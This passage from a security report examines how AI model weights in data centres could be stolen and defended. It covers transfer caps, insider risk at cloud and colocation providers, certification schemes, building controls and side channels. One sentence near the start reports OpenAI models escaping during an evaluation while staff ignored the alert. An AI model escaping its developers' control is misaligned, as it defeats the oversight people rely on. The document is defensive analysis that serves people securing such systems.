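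That figure is too reassuring. Brown and colleagues argue that thieves could compress weights far more than usual. They conclude that defenders should divide transfer times by 16, a reduction shown on a small model, and perhaps by as much as 100. The table shows how much this matters, assuming the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, so a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

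| Amount the thief must send | Time at the spare rate | Chance of going unnoticed, *p* = 5% | Chance of going unnoticed, *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 2 terabytes | 333 days | Almost zero | 4% |
| One sixteenth | 21 days | 34% | 81% |
| One hundredth | 3 days | 84% | 97% |

Any figure for the daily chance of detection is a guess. Salt Typhoon's campaign went on for years, which suggests the chance is low, but a monitor that watches a few exits for one kind of transfer should detect more than a carrier searching its whole network. Someone also has to act on the alarm. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw an alert about their escaping models and let the evaluation continue.

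Richer output, such as speech, requires a higher cap than text. Half an hour of compressed speech takes about 7 megabytes, more than 200 times as much as ten pages of text. If every user listened to that much each day, the spare tenth would be enough to send the full, uncompressed model in less than two days.

The developer's own transfers of weights are even harder to fit under a bandwidth cap, because a cap low enough to make theft take months would delay a new release by just as long. One solution is to keep a low cap on the servers that answer users and send models over a separate link, which connects only to approved destinations and requires approval from two people. This helps much less when a training run is split between sites, because the link between them must always be fast, and a stolen copy of the model would add no more traffic than one ordinary exchange of model updates.

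An egress limit set in software on a server fails if an intruder controls that server, which is one reason RAND's SL4 calls for hardware enforcement. In a rented cluster the provider usually runs the outside links, so the developer may need the provider to install and maintain the limit. The limit has to cover the management network as well as the main exits, and it can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

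## Provider staff, technicians and contractors

Many of the people who could carry a drive out of a data centre have permission to be there. Operators need staff to replace failed parts, update software, connect cables and keep the cooling running, and each job requires some access. The AI developer usually doesn't hire these workers and may not know who they are.

### What each role can reach

The table gives typical access. Operators divide the work differently, and a careful one gives each person much less.

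| Role | What the person can normally reach | Main danger to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud engineer | Control plane, management network and the software beneath tenants' machines, often remotely | Copying or altering data with the provider's own tools |
| Hardware technician | Servers, drives and cables during repairs | Removing a part or adding a device |
| Colocation technician | Cross-connects and shared rooms; a tenant's cage when the tenant asks for help | Carrying out a forged request |
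| Maintenance contractor | Power, cooling and fire systems, sometimes in rooms with servers | Stopping a training run or planting a device |
| Guard | Doors, visitor lists and cameras | Letting someone in |
| Executive | Little directly, but has authority over the people above | Ordering staff to bypass a control |

Cloud engineers are probably the most serious risk. They can work on many servers from another country, and a theft may look like routine maintenance. A technician has to be in the building and can usually reach only a few racks at a time. A drive that a technician removes is useless if the developer encrypted it and kept the key elsewhere. But the weights in a running accelerator's memory are normally unencrypted and are much harder to protect from someone standing in front of the machine.

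Guards and maintenance contractors normally have no login, so they would probably need a skilled accomplice to steal a model. They can do damage alone, though. Someone who works on the cooling could stop a training run, and the developer would lose all the work since the last checkpoint and the time needed for repairs.

Executives seldom touch a server, but they can tell technicians and contractors to ignore a rule. Most controls on staff assume that management wants the rules enforced.

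### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held sensitive information just below the classified level, some of which directly supported military operations. The department let only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents handle such data, so Microsoft used Americans as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

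Microsoft engineers in China filed requests and met Americans called "digital escorts" on video calls. The engineers sent commands, which the escorts entered into the U.S. government's cloud. Escorts had security clearances, but many lacked the skill to judge what they were typing. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's staff in China.

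Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He thought the escorted engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data and that a US employee reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox, but it would not explain how the review worked. ProPublica did not find that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack, but acknowledged that this would be difficult to know.

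Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department that month. ProPublica reported that the company also confirmed using similar escorts in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service for public bodies. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, and ordered an outside audit. A law signed in December 2025 bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked at the end of that month about the status of the investigation and audit.

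The Defense Department had strict rules about who could handle its data and an agency to review its suppliers' security plans, but senior officials said they hadn't known about the engineers in China. Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the escorts. The 125-page plan it submitted in February 2025, which ProPublica obtained, mentions escorts for "non-screened personnel" about two-thirds of the way through but doesn't mention China or foreign engineers. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called it a case of "not asking the perfect question".

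An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If it asks whether unscreened staff have access to its servers, it may get a reassuring answer from a provider whose unscreened staff dictate commands for someone else to enter. The developer would learn more by asking who decides which commands run and whether anyone else present understands them.

### The theft of Google's data-centre designs

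Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole secrets from his employer rather than from a tenant. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. By early 2023 Ding was founding an AI company in China. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

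Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The trade-secret convictions stood.

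Each of those counts carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

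The charges did not involve model weights or customers' data. But Anthropic runs Claude on Google's chips, and documents like these could help a thief look for weaknesses in the hardware or run a stolen model efficiently.

The case also raises doubts about detection. According to the ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. Yet the uploads continued for almost a year, and Ding stayed at Google for about eight months after they ended. The 2,000 pages are only about 6 megabytes of text, so limits on large transfers would not have stopped him.

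### Stolen logins at two Asian operators

An honest technician can also do harm by following an impostor's instructions. Colocation tenants often send instructions through a customer website. Depending on the operator, they can use it to give visitors access, arrange for equipment to be moved in or out, or ask for "remote hands", a technician who works on the tenant's servers for them.

In 2021 hackers obtained logins for the customer websites of two large operators, GDS of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) of Singapore. This affected about 2,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Scored Corporate Giants' Logins for Data Centers* (2023), which relies on the security firm Resecurity. Resecurity's *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* adds that at the Chinese operator the hackers also took a list of security cameras and got into an email account that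 staff used to register visitors. A spy could have used that account to learn which employees a company sends to look after its servers.

Resecurity first warned the operators in September 2021. By its account, they began forcing customers to change their passwords only around January 2023. On 28 January the hackers offered the data for sale. Some affected companies told Resecurity that nobody had warned them about the leak.

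STT GDC (2023) denied that the logins could let anyone into a building. It said that outside companies host its customer websites, which have no connection to its building systems or to customers' equipment. It also said that it had acted immediately in 2021 and found no unauthorised access or data loss, and that the stolen logins had long been invalid. The statement covers only STT GDC. Bloomberg Law reports that the hackers did log into some accounts.

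STT GDC says customers use its website to book deliveries and request cross-connects, both of which staff then handle in the building. A website login doesn't open doors, as the company points out, but if staff act on the online request alone, a stolen password may be enough to get a package inside or a cable connected. The password is much less useful if staff first call a known contact or require a letter of authority, as STACK does for its meet-me rooms. Resecurity doesn't report that anyone used the logins to enter a building or reach a server.

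### Are a host's staff insiders?

In November 2025, a dispute about Anthropic's security promises depended on whether a host's staff count as insiders. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to make some of its models "highly protected" against theft by most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate espionage teams. The promise excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, but the company didn't fully define "insider".

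Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the company was probably breaking this promise. His argument went roughly as follows:

1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so its weights must be in many of their ordinary data centres.
2. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the company's own spies would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines and could alter the access records.
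3. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without great difficulty.
4. Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those of its hosts.

Habryka didn't consider it especially reckless to host Claude there. He objected that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same standard in every cloud, without exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said the attack fell outside the policy because an update in May 2025 had excluded sophisticated insiders. He took "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, citing a US government definition. He argued that it made sense to group them together because anyone with authorised access is hard to guard against, and a company already has reasons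 to keep that group small and vetted.

Habryka answered that this reading would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. The difference matters because one dishonest person may be enough. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of turning thief in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* were 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would be 0.7% with 75 people and 22% with 2,500.

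Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to *systems that process* weights. A data-centre manager may have such access without permission to see the weights themselves. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights and didn't know why the policy used the broader wording.

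Under Karnofsky's narrower meaning, Anthropic did promise to resist a technician who can reach a server but has no permission to see the weights. Karnofsky had the impression that the company could do this, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought this was unlikely.

Habryka had the better case on the wording. The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers, and few readers would guess that a promise to resist corporate spies excluded executives at the companies holding the weights. Neither man offered public evidence that settles whether Anthropic's protections would have failed. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic has since replaced the policy with version 3.0, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call its most significant update yet.

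### Would a provider steal from its customer?

Some critics thought Habryka's scenario was far-fetched. Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. Another critic argued on social media that the theft would be a felony, that executives could go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any gain.

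Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. But he pointed to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests at enormous eventual cost and, in his view, had much less to gain.

He also described a case where theft might look profitable. Suppose 30% of a company's value depends on having the best model, stealing a rival's weights raises the company's chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value. If getting caught would destroy a fraction *L* of that value, the expected loss is 0.1 × *L*. The theft is profitable in expectation only if *L* is below 30%.

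The example probably makes theft look more attractive than it is. A 10% chance of getting caught seems low when several departments would have to help and the company's own researchers would have to use what was stolen. The calculation also leaves out the prison time executives would face. The year covered by Habryka's 6% has passed with no public sign of an attempt, although a successful one might not leave any.

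The deterrent is weaker for an employee acting alone, who doesn't have a company's market value to lose. Ding's sentence of less than a year will not deter everyone, especially someone who expects to leave the country with something worth billions. For most developers, a bribed or disgruntled engineer at the provider is a more likely threat than a conspiracy led by its chief executive.

### Renting from a rival developer

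A host that also builds frontier models has a use for the weights as well as access to the machines. An ordinary data-centre company that stole a model would have to find a buyer, or build a business around something it couldn't admit to having. A rival developer already has the researchers and chips it would need to study the stolen model's design, train its own model on that model's answers, or learn how far behind it was.

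Google has been both host and competitor to Anthropic for as long as it has hosted Claude. SpaceX, which develops Grok, has also hosted a competitor's models since 2026. SpaceX's top executives are responsible for both the data centres and the competing models, so the people with the most authority over the machines also have the strongest motive to misuse it.

A rival could also learn a lot without accessing the weights. Staff who run a cluster can usually see how many chips are busy, how much power they draw and when jobs fail. This may let them tell when a large training run starts and how well it is going.

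None of this is evidence that Google or SpaceX has misused its access. Both earn large sums from Anthropic, and misuse would risk losing that business and other customers. But Anthropic has good reason to ask which of each host's employees can administer the machines it uses, whether any of them also work on the host's rival models, and who would tell Anthropic if either changed.

### Controls on operator access

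Providers can require two people to approve any sensitive action. In the illustrative group of 2,500 staff, the chance that at least two start stealing in the same year is a little under 3%, compared with 22% for at least one, and the two would still have to find each other. This helps only if the approvers are independent and understand what they approve. Two employees who take orders from the same dishonest executive are not independent. Microsoft's escorts added a second person to every session, but many couldn't judge the commands.

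The Pentagon addressed this weakness in September 2025. ProPublica reports that escorts must now be technically qualified in the system they give access to. Cloud providers must also log the identities of the escort and the foreign engineer, the engineer's country, the commands they ran and any settings they changed.

Some providers offer commercial customers a log of staff access to their data, and a few let the customer approve or refuse each request. The provider writes the log, so a theft with executive backing might never appear in it. Logs also usually reveal a theft only after it has happened. One escort told ProPublica that malicious work would certainly get caught, but had "no idea" whether it would be caught before it did damage.

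Vetting mainly helps screen out people whose past contains warning signs. A security clearance is little evidence of technical skill, as the escort programme showed, and a check at hiring can't predict what someone will do years later. Ding had worked at Google for three years before he began to steal. Repeated checks help more, as does removing access a person no longer needs.

The strongest of these controls is a system with no operator login. Amazon says even its most senior engineers have no way to log in to its Nitro servers and read a customer's data. Staff maintain the machines through a limited set of commands, none of which exposes the contents of a tenant's memory. Because staff have no tool for reading this data, customers are protected from a dishonest engineer and from an executive who orders an engineer to look.

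However, people still write the software that enforces this restriction, and a malicious update could remove it. Amazon therefore has to protect the process for approving updates at least as carefully as the servers. Nitro also doesn't settle the dispute over physical access. When a participant in the debate cited Nitro against Habryka, Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. He noted that Anthropic had published a paper on what it would take to stop them, and that most of those measures were not yet standard in data centres. The measures rely largely on hardware that locks out its own operator.

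### Who checks the controls

Tenants can rarely inspect these controls, so they depend on outside reviewers, whom the provider usually pays. Amazon hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review Nitro's design, and NCC Group found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". The review is better evidence than Amazon's word alone, but it can't show that every server in every data centre matches the design. It also didn't cover machines at Google, Microsoft, SpaceX or smaller cloud companies.

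The US government's approval programme for cloud services, FedRAMP, has a similar weakness, because the company under assessment chooses and pays its outside assessors. Microsoft hired a firm called Kratos, and one of its former employees told ProPublica, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos "vehemently denies" this and points to the industry body that accredits and audits it for impartiality. Microsoft says it showed Kratos how the escort system worked, but it never demonstrated the system directly to federal officials.

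Government reviewers don't always get enough information either. In 2024 they examined one of Microsoft's largest cloud products and complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation", according to Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*. Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protected sensitive data moving between servers. The programme approved the product even though the reviewers could not vouch for its security.

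A developer that leases a whole cluster has more bargaining power than most cloud customers. Before signing, it can demand the right to send its own auditors, station its own staff in the building, and receive access records directly from the door and server systems. These rights are much harder to get for inference, where a developer may use part of a provider's capacity in dozens of ordinary data centres that serve thousands of other customers.

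## Physical security grades for data centres

A developer that can't send its own inspectors into a data centre often has to rely on the certificates the building already holds. The best known, the Uptime Institute's Tiers I to IV, grade availability, meaning how reliably the building's power and cooling keep its computers running. People sometimes mistake these tiers for grades of security.

### What the Tiers measure

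A Tier I data centre has a dedicated space for servers, an uninterruptible power supply, its own cooling and a generator (Uptime Institute, 2021). Tier II adds spare units. Tier III adds a second route for power and cooling, so staff can take any part out of service without stopping the computers. A Tier IV site also keeps running when a part fails unexpectedly.

Uptime thoroughly tests whether a data centre can keep running when equipment fails. Before it certifies a finished building, its consultants compare the equipment with the drawings, watch demonstrations and end with a "pull the plug" test. These tests provide little evidence about whether the building would stop a thief.

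Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* lists physical security among 20 subjects that its assessors consider. But according to the security vendor TSS's *Why Data Center Physical Security Is More Critical Than Ever*, it isn't one of the main things that separate one Tier from the next. A developer therefore can't assume that a Tier IV building has better guards or stronger doors than a Tier II building.

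The lack of a Tier certificate is not a bad sign either. According to AWS's *Uptime Institute Tiers*, Amazon generally designs its data centres so that staff can maintain them without a shutdown, but has chosen not to hold a certificate.

### Schemes that cover intruders

ANSI/TIA-942, a standard from the US Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), grades security as well as reliability. It is easy to confuse with Uptime's scheme, which also has four levels and uses the same names for the top two, "concurrently maintainable" and "fault tolerant". TIA (2024) describes Rated-3 buildings as having improved physical security and Rated-4 buildings as having the highest level. It also says Rated-4 buildings are protected against "almost all physical events", which could include both burglaries and floods.

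The European standard EN 50600 is more specific about intruders. Like its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 22237, it divides a data centre into spaces and gives each space a protection class.

| Scheme | Physical protection it covers | Attacker it assumes | How assessors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime Tiers I–IV | Mainly power and cooling; security plays a minor part | None; the Tiers address breakdowns and maintenance | Document review, site visit, live tests of power and cooling |
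| ANSI/TIA-942, Rated 1–4 | The whole building, with more security at higher ratings | None named | Document review for a design certificate, on-site inspection for a facilities certificate |
| EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 | Fences, doors, visitors, racks, cameras, alarms and lighting, space by space | Whatever the operator's risk analysis identifies | EN 50600 has no official method, so certifiers use their own |
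| ISO 27001 | 14 physical controls within a company-wide security system | Whatever the company's risk assessment identifies | Audit |

ISO 27001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP High all cover information security broadly, and the physical security of buildings is only one part of each. ISO 27001 is a standard for how an organisation manages information security, SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company's controls, and FedRAMP High is the strictest level of the US cloud approval programme, with controls taken from NIST's catalogue. The Foundation for American Innovation found that ISO 27001, SOC 2 and the NIST catalogue work well in ordinary data centres but were not designed for AI training.

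Unlike RAND's security levels, the schemes in the table don't specify a type of attacker. A developer therefore can't tell from a top grade whether a building could stop a criminal gang, let alone a state.

EN 50600 does include a useful way of thinking about the problem. CENELEC's *prEN 50600-1* (2026), a draft of the next edition of the standard's general part, recommends that barriers delay an intruder for longer than it takes to stop them. If the barriers take *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ₙ minutes to get through, and guards need *R* minutes to respond, the building needs

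*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ > *R*.

Guards can respond to an intruder only after something alerts them. Suppose a fence takes one minute to get through, the building's door three, the computer room's door four and a customer's cage two. If an alarm sounds as the intruder starts on the fence, guards have ten minutes, which is enough if they arrive within six. If the first alarm sounds when the intruder opens the computer room, they have only the two minutes it takes to get through the cage.

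The draft does not assign one protection class to a whole data centre, so an operator's claim to run a "Class 4 data centre" can be true of some of its rooms at most. TÜV NORD's *EN 50600 Data Center Standard* explains that the intrusion classes follow EN 1627, a standard for how well parts of a building resist forced entry. Rooms that hold electrical and cooling equipment must be in class 3, the second highest.

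Certificates under EN 50600 are hard to compare. TÜV NORD says the standard has no official rules for assessing a building, so each certifier interprets it differently. TÜV NORD benefits from making this point because it sells assessments based on its own criteria, but a developer comparing two buildings should still ask which criteria each certifier used.

The draft also defines physical security as protecting a data centre's availability, and a risk as an event that disrupts the service. Secretly copying a model's weights disrupts nothing, so it falls outside that definition of risk. The part of EN 50600 on security systems is broader. The edition published by Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2021), covers a "surreptitious attack" as well as an attack by force, and defines an "authorized person" as someone the operator has assessed before giving them access. But an operator could follow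 the general part faithfully and still plan mostly for fires, power cuts and vandals.

A certificate may also cover only the plans. Both Uptime and TIA certify designs separately from finished buildings, and Uptime says builders make mistakes in carrying out more than 85% of designs. Uptime sells the inspections that find these mistakes, so it benefits from a high figure. Still, an AI developer choosing a building should ask for the certificate for the finished building, which requires a site visit. TIA's facilities certificate lasts three years, with a further audit in each of the first two years.

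According to TIA (2026), more than 800 data centres hold TIA-942 certificates. TIA is now writing an addendum for AI data centres, due in mid-2027, which will cover cabling, cooling and electrical systems. TIA's announcement does not mention protection against intruders.

Audits and inspections can establish that a door has a lock and that guards keep a visitor log, but they are less likely to reveal whether a confident stranger could talk their way in. Large cloud companies and banks therefore hire specialists to try to get past their defences, according to *Data center security*, a report for the Uptime Institute (Ascierto and Traver, 2021). Sometimes a data centre's customers hire the testers, which makes it harder for the staff to anticipate the test. For a developer, a recent test of this kind is probably better evidence than any of the certificates.

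### From the fence to the rack

Ascierto and Traver divide a data centre's defences into four layers: the site, the building, the computer room, and the rack or cage. In a typical colocation building, a tenant shares the first three with the other tenants.

A data centre site may have a fence, cameras and a gate at its edge. Stricter operators search vehicles or make visitors park outside and ride in with a guard. But colocation buildings are often near city centres, where customers can reach them easily, and may have little land around them. Some small ones have only a receptionist in the lobby.

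Staff at the entrance check each visitor's identity and confirm that a tenant or the operator expects them. Many buildings then have a people trap, a small space between two doors that lets one person through at a time. The loading bay is a second way in. A careful operator rejects unexpected deliveries and scans packages. It then locks them up until the right customer collects them, because someone could tamper with a server while it waits.

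Authorised people from many companies may pass through the computer room in a day. Ascierto and Traver call it the most vulnerable area, since anyone inside is close to the machines and cables. Guards can keep out people with no business there, but every tenant's engineers and contractors have a legitimate reason to enter.

Only the cage belongs to one tenant. It is usually made of wire mesh, and some operators offer a double mesh too fine to pass a memory stick through. The cage should have a ceiling, and its mesh should continue down to the solid floor, because many computer rooms have raised floors with space for cables underneath. The tenant decides who may enter and can ask for access records, motion sensors and cameras. It can also keep its name off its equipment.

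In the earlier example, a hostile tenant with a valid badge would walk past the fence and both doors without delay, leaving only the neighbour's cage, which would hold for two minutes. That is why Ascierto and Traver rate colocation's ability to isolate risk as low, and that of the largest cloud companies' own sites and high-security government sites as high. A developer can regain some of this protection by renting a whole room or building, but other companies may still share the site.

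Other shared spaces are easier to overlook. CENELEC's draft notes that a data centre may share its entrances, loading bays, generators, transformers, cooling rooms and telecoms cable entry rooms with the rest of the building. A developer with an excellent cage may therefore have no control over who enters the room that supplies its electricity.

Many data centres spend 5% or less of their construction budget on physical protection, and large companies building at scale sometimes spend under 1%, according to Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, whose members sell such protection. For running costs, Uptime Institute's *Technologies and strategies to reduce risk* (2023) gives a common figure of around 5% and an extreme of 30%. Percentages are a poor guide for AI data centres because the computers cost so much that even a small share can be a large sum. On a $10 billion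 site, 1% would be $100 million.

Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that owners mostly decide what physical protection a data centre needs, and that the Trump administration has not signalled that it wants new requirements. A tenant that needs more than the standard package has to negotiate for it.

### Hostile companies next door

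Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that a Chinese company wouldn't need to hack an American AI developer if it could rent space beside it. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman is a law student who previously worked as an AI engineer in the federal government. Their argument has several steps:

1. Colocation tenants share a building, and contractors constantly enter it to replace equipment.
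2. A tenant or technician who visits regularly could plant a listening device nearby or swap a component for an altered one.
3. Chinese law obliges Chinese companies to help their country's intelligence services.
4. American and Chinese companies are competing for scarce space in the same markets, especially in Southeast Asia, and landlords rarely disclose who their other tenants are.

Shah and Feldman say colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity. The first figure counts buildings, so it gives a small city-centre site the same weight as OpenAI's campus in Abilene. Because it covers only "public" data centres, it also presumably excludes those that companies run for their own use, which would raise colocation's share. The share of capacity is a better measure of what is at stake, but it doesn't show how much of that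 capacity holds frontier models or has a Chinese tenant nearby.

They also warn that an American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant. That doesn't describe the largest training sites, where one developer's chips fill whole buildings. The warning is more relevant to inference and smaller jobs, and it also applies to the network equipment that developers keep in shared buildings to connect with carriers and clouds.

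Shah and Feldman do not name a case in which one tenant tampered with another's equipment. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned data facility in Wyoming that US officials shut down in 2024 because they were worried about a nearby nuclear missile base.

By 2021, the Uptime Institute had been collecting reports of abnormal incidents for 27 years without recording an outage caused by sabotage. Ascierto and Traver add that some of the many incidents recorded as human error could have involved unauthorised actions. The records also concern failures, so a spy who planted a device without causing one would not appear in them.

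There is some circumstantial evidence. The House report on Chinese state-owned carriers showed that neighbours of this kind exist. In August a criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen contracts and building diagrams from CyrusOne, a data-centre company that Microsoft and Meta use, according to TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider*. The group demanded $13 million. If the claim is true, anyone who buys the diagrams could use them to plan a break-in.

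The threat of a planted device is plausible but unproven. Foreign governments have repeatedly got what they wanted with stolen keys and software flaws, which they can use from their own country. Planting a device means sending a person who might get caught, so it would make most sense against a developer whose network is too well defended to attack remotely. As developers improve their software security, planting devices may become more attractive.

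The cheapest precaution, which Shah and Feldman suggest, is for developers to find out who their neighbours are. A landlord may refuse to name its customers, but it might agree to notify a large tenant before renting out the space next door, or to keep that space empty. Contracts can also require the landlord to record every visit to the room and escort contractors.

### Thefts and attacks in 2026

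AI hardware is valuable enough to attract ordinary thieves. Experts estimate that they have stolen more than $100 million of AI data-centre components since June, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the losses in the hundreds of millions. The thieves hack accounts and fake GPS signals, and they send some of the hardware to China.

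Criminals who steal hardware shipments on the road avoid the fences, guards and cages that protect a data centre. New chips hold no weights, so the developer loses money and time but not a model. The greater danger is that someone with the same access to a shipment tampers with the hardware and lets the delivery continue. Hardware leaving a data centre for repair or disposal should also be protected, because its drives may still hold data.

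Data centres have also become military targets. Bloomberg Government reports that drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Middle East in March, causing temporary outages. Iran warned that it might strike other American technology companies next. Ordinary physical security does little against an air attack. A developer can protect its work by keeping copies of its checkpoints elsewhere, but it must then guard those copies too.

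### Power, cooling and door controls

An attacker can also stop a data centre's computers through the building control systems that operators use to monitor and adjust power, cooling, fire suppression and door locks. These systems are often older and less well defended than the servers.

Many of these systems can be reached over a network. Ascierto and Traver report that by 2021 at least 90% of uninterruptible power supplies above a small-to-medium size could be managed remotely. Installers often left the factory passwords unchanged. In a February 2021 demonstration, the security firm Phobos Group found more than 98,000 industrial control systems exposed to the internet worldwide, some of them in data centres. It used the default password to log in to one that controlled cooling units. An intruder could have changed the temperature settings and the alarms.

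The demonstration is more than five years old, and the count includes factories and other sites. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Security Survey 2025* (2025), 38% of operators who answered the question let suppliers or other outside companies connect to their data centres' internal networks. Fewer than half had a dedicated cybersecurity team. But only 9% named building controls and similar devices as a common cause of their security problems over the past three years, so ordinary software faults are still a much more frequent cause.

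The main danger for an AI developer is sabotage. Chips overheat quickly without cooling, so an attacker who stopped it could halt a training run. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that people "aren't thinking about" these systems, although someone who compromised them could effectively shut down all the computers.

A high Uptime Tier gives limited protection against deliberate attacks. A Tier IV building has spare equipment because parts fail at random, and two separate cooling systems rarely fail in the same hour. But if one control system manages both, an attacker can switch off both. The usual precautions are to keep building controls on a separate network, change default passwords, limit suppliers' remote access, and make sure staff can run the equipment by hand.

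Colocation makes this harder because the landlord runs the controls for every tenant, so a developer could lose a training run to an attack aimed at another tenant. The developer can't fix the controls itself, but it can ask who may log in to them. It can also install its own temperature and power sensors, which would warn it even if an intruder had silenced the landlord's alarms.

Unlike other building systems, door controls can expose a facility to theft as well as sabotage. Someone who controls the badge system may be able to open a room or erase the record of a visit. A mechanical lock on the cage, with a key that only the tenant holds, doesn't depend on that system.

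IAPS says attackers could tamper with equipment before it is installed, including cables, cooling and power systems, and considers parts made in China especially risky. Building equipment usually gets less scrutiny than servers, although RAND's SL3 covers suppliers of both.

### Electromagnetic emissions

Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals as they work, and their power use varies with what they are calculating. IAPS warns that an attacker who measures these emissions may be able to work out secrets such as encryption keys. This is another kind of side channel, but it needs no program on the victim's machine and no connection to its network, so software monitoring wouldn't detect it.

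As with other side channels, keys are a much more realistic target than the weights. How well an attack would work on a modern AI cluster is uncertain, because thousands of chips running side by side may mask the signal from the targeted chip. But IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended, and independent researchers struggle to test it because manufacturers keep the designs secret.

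Ordinary certificates offer little reassurance against spying through electromagnetic emissions. EN 50600 treats electromagnetic interference as an environmental hazard, like dust or flooding, that could make equipment malfunction. Its part on security systems and the international version, ISO/IEC (2024), both exclude electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns whether devices disturb one another and is also separate from spying. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that current standards rarely recommend adequate controls on emissions except for sites that handle classified information.

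The standard defence against signals leaking from equipment is to keep outsiders at a distance, enclose the equipment in metal shielding, and filter the power and data lines that leave the room. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver 200 metres away gets one ten-thousandth of the power that reaches a receiver 2 metres away. A remote campus with a perimeter fence far from its buildings already has this protection, but a colocation tenant lacks it because a neighbour's rack may be 2 metres from its own.

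Shielding the building doesn't protect a developer from a hostile tenant, who would be inside the shielding. Ascierto and Traver list metal cladding on the outside walls among the most advanced protections a data centre can have, but the developer would need shielding around its own room or cage, with separate filters on its power supply.

IAPS points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later. A developer that leases a campus before construction, as OpenAI has done in Ohio, can ask for shielded rooms and separate power in the plans. A developer that moves into a finished building mostly has to accept the existing walls and wiring.

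## Encrypting model weights while they are in use

Fences and shielding keep people away from a server, and encryption can protect the weights if someone reaches it anyway. A developer can easily encrypt weights on a disk or a network link, but keeping them encrypted while the model is running is much harder.

A model produces an answer by multiplying its weights, layer by layer, by numbers that represent the user's request. The chip needs the unencrypted weights to do this. If encryption has turned a weight of 0.01 into a random-looking number, multiplying by that number gives a meaningless result. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes it as too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need.

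The weights therefore stay readable in memory for as long as the service runs. According to the AI developer Cohere's *Security Model*, the infrastructure provider of a rented machine "can read anything in host memory" unless the customer uses confidential computing.

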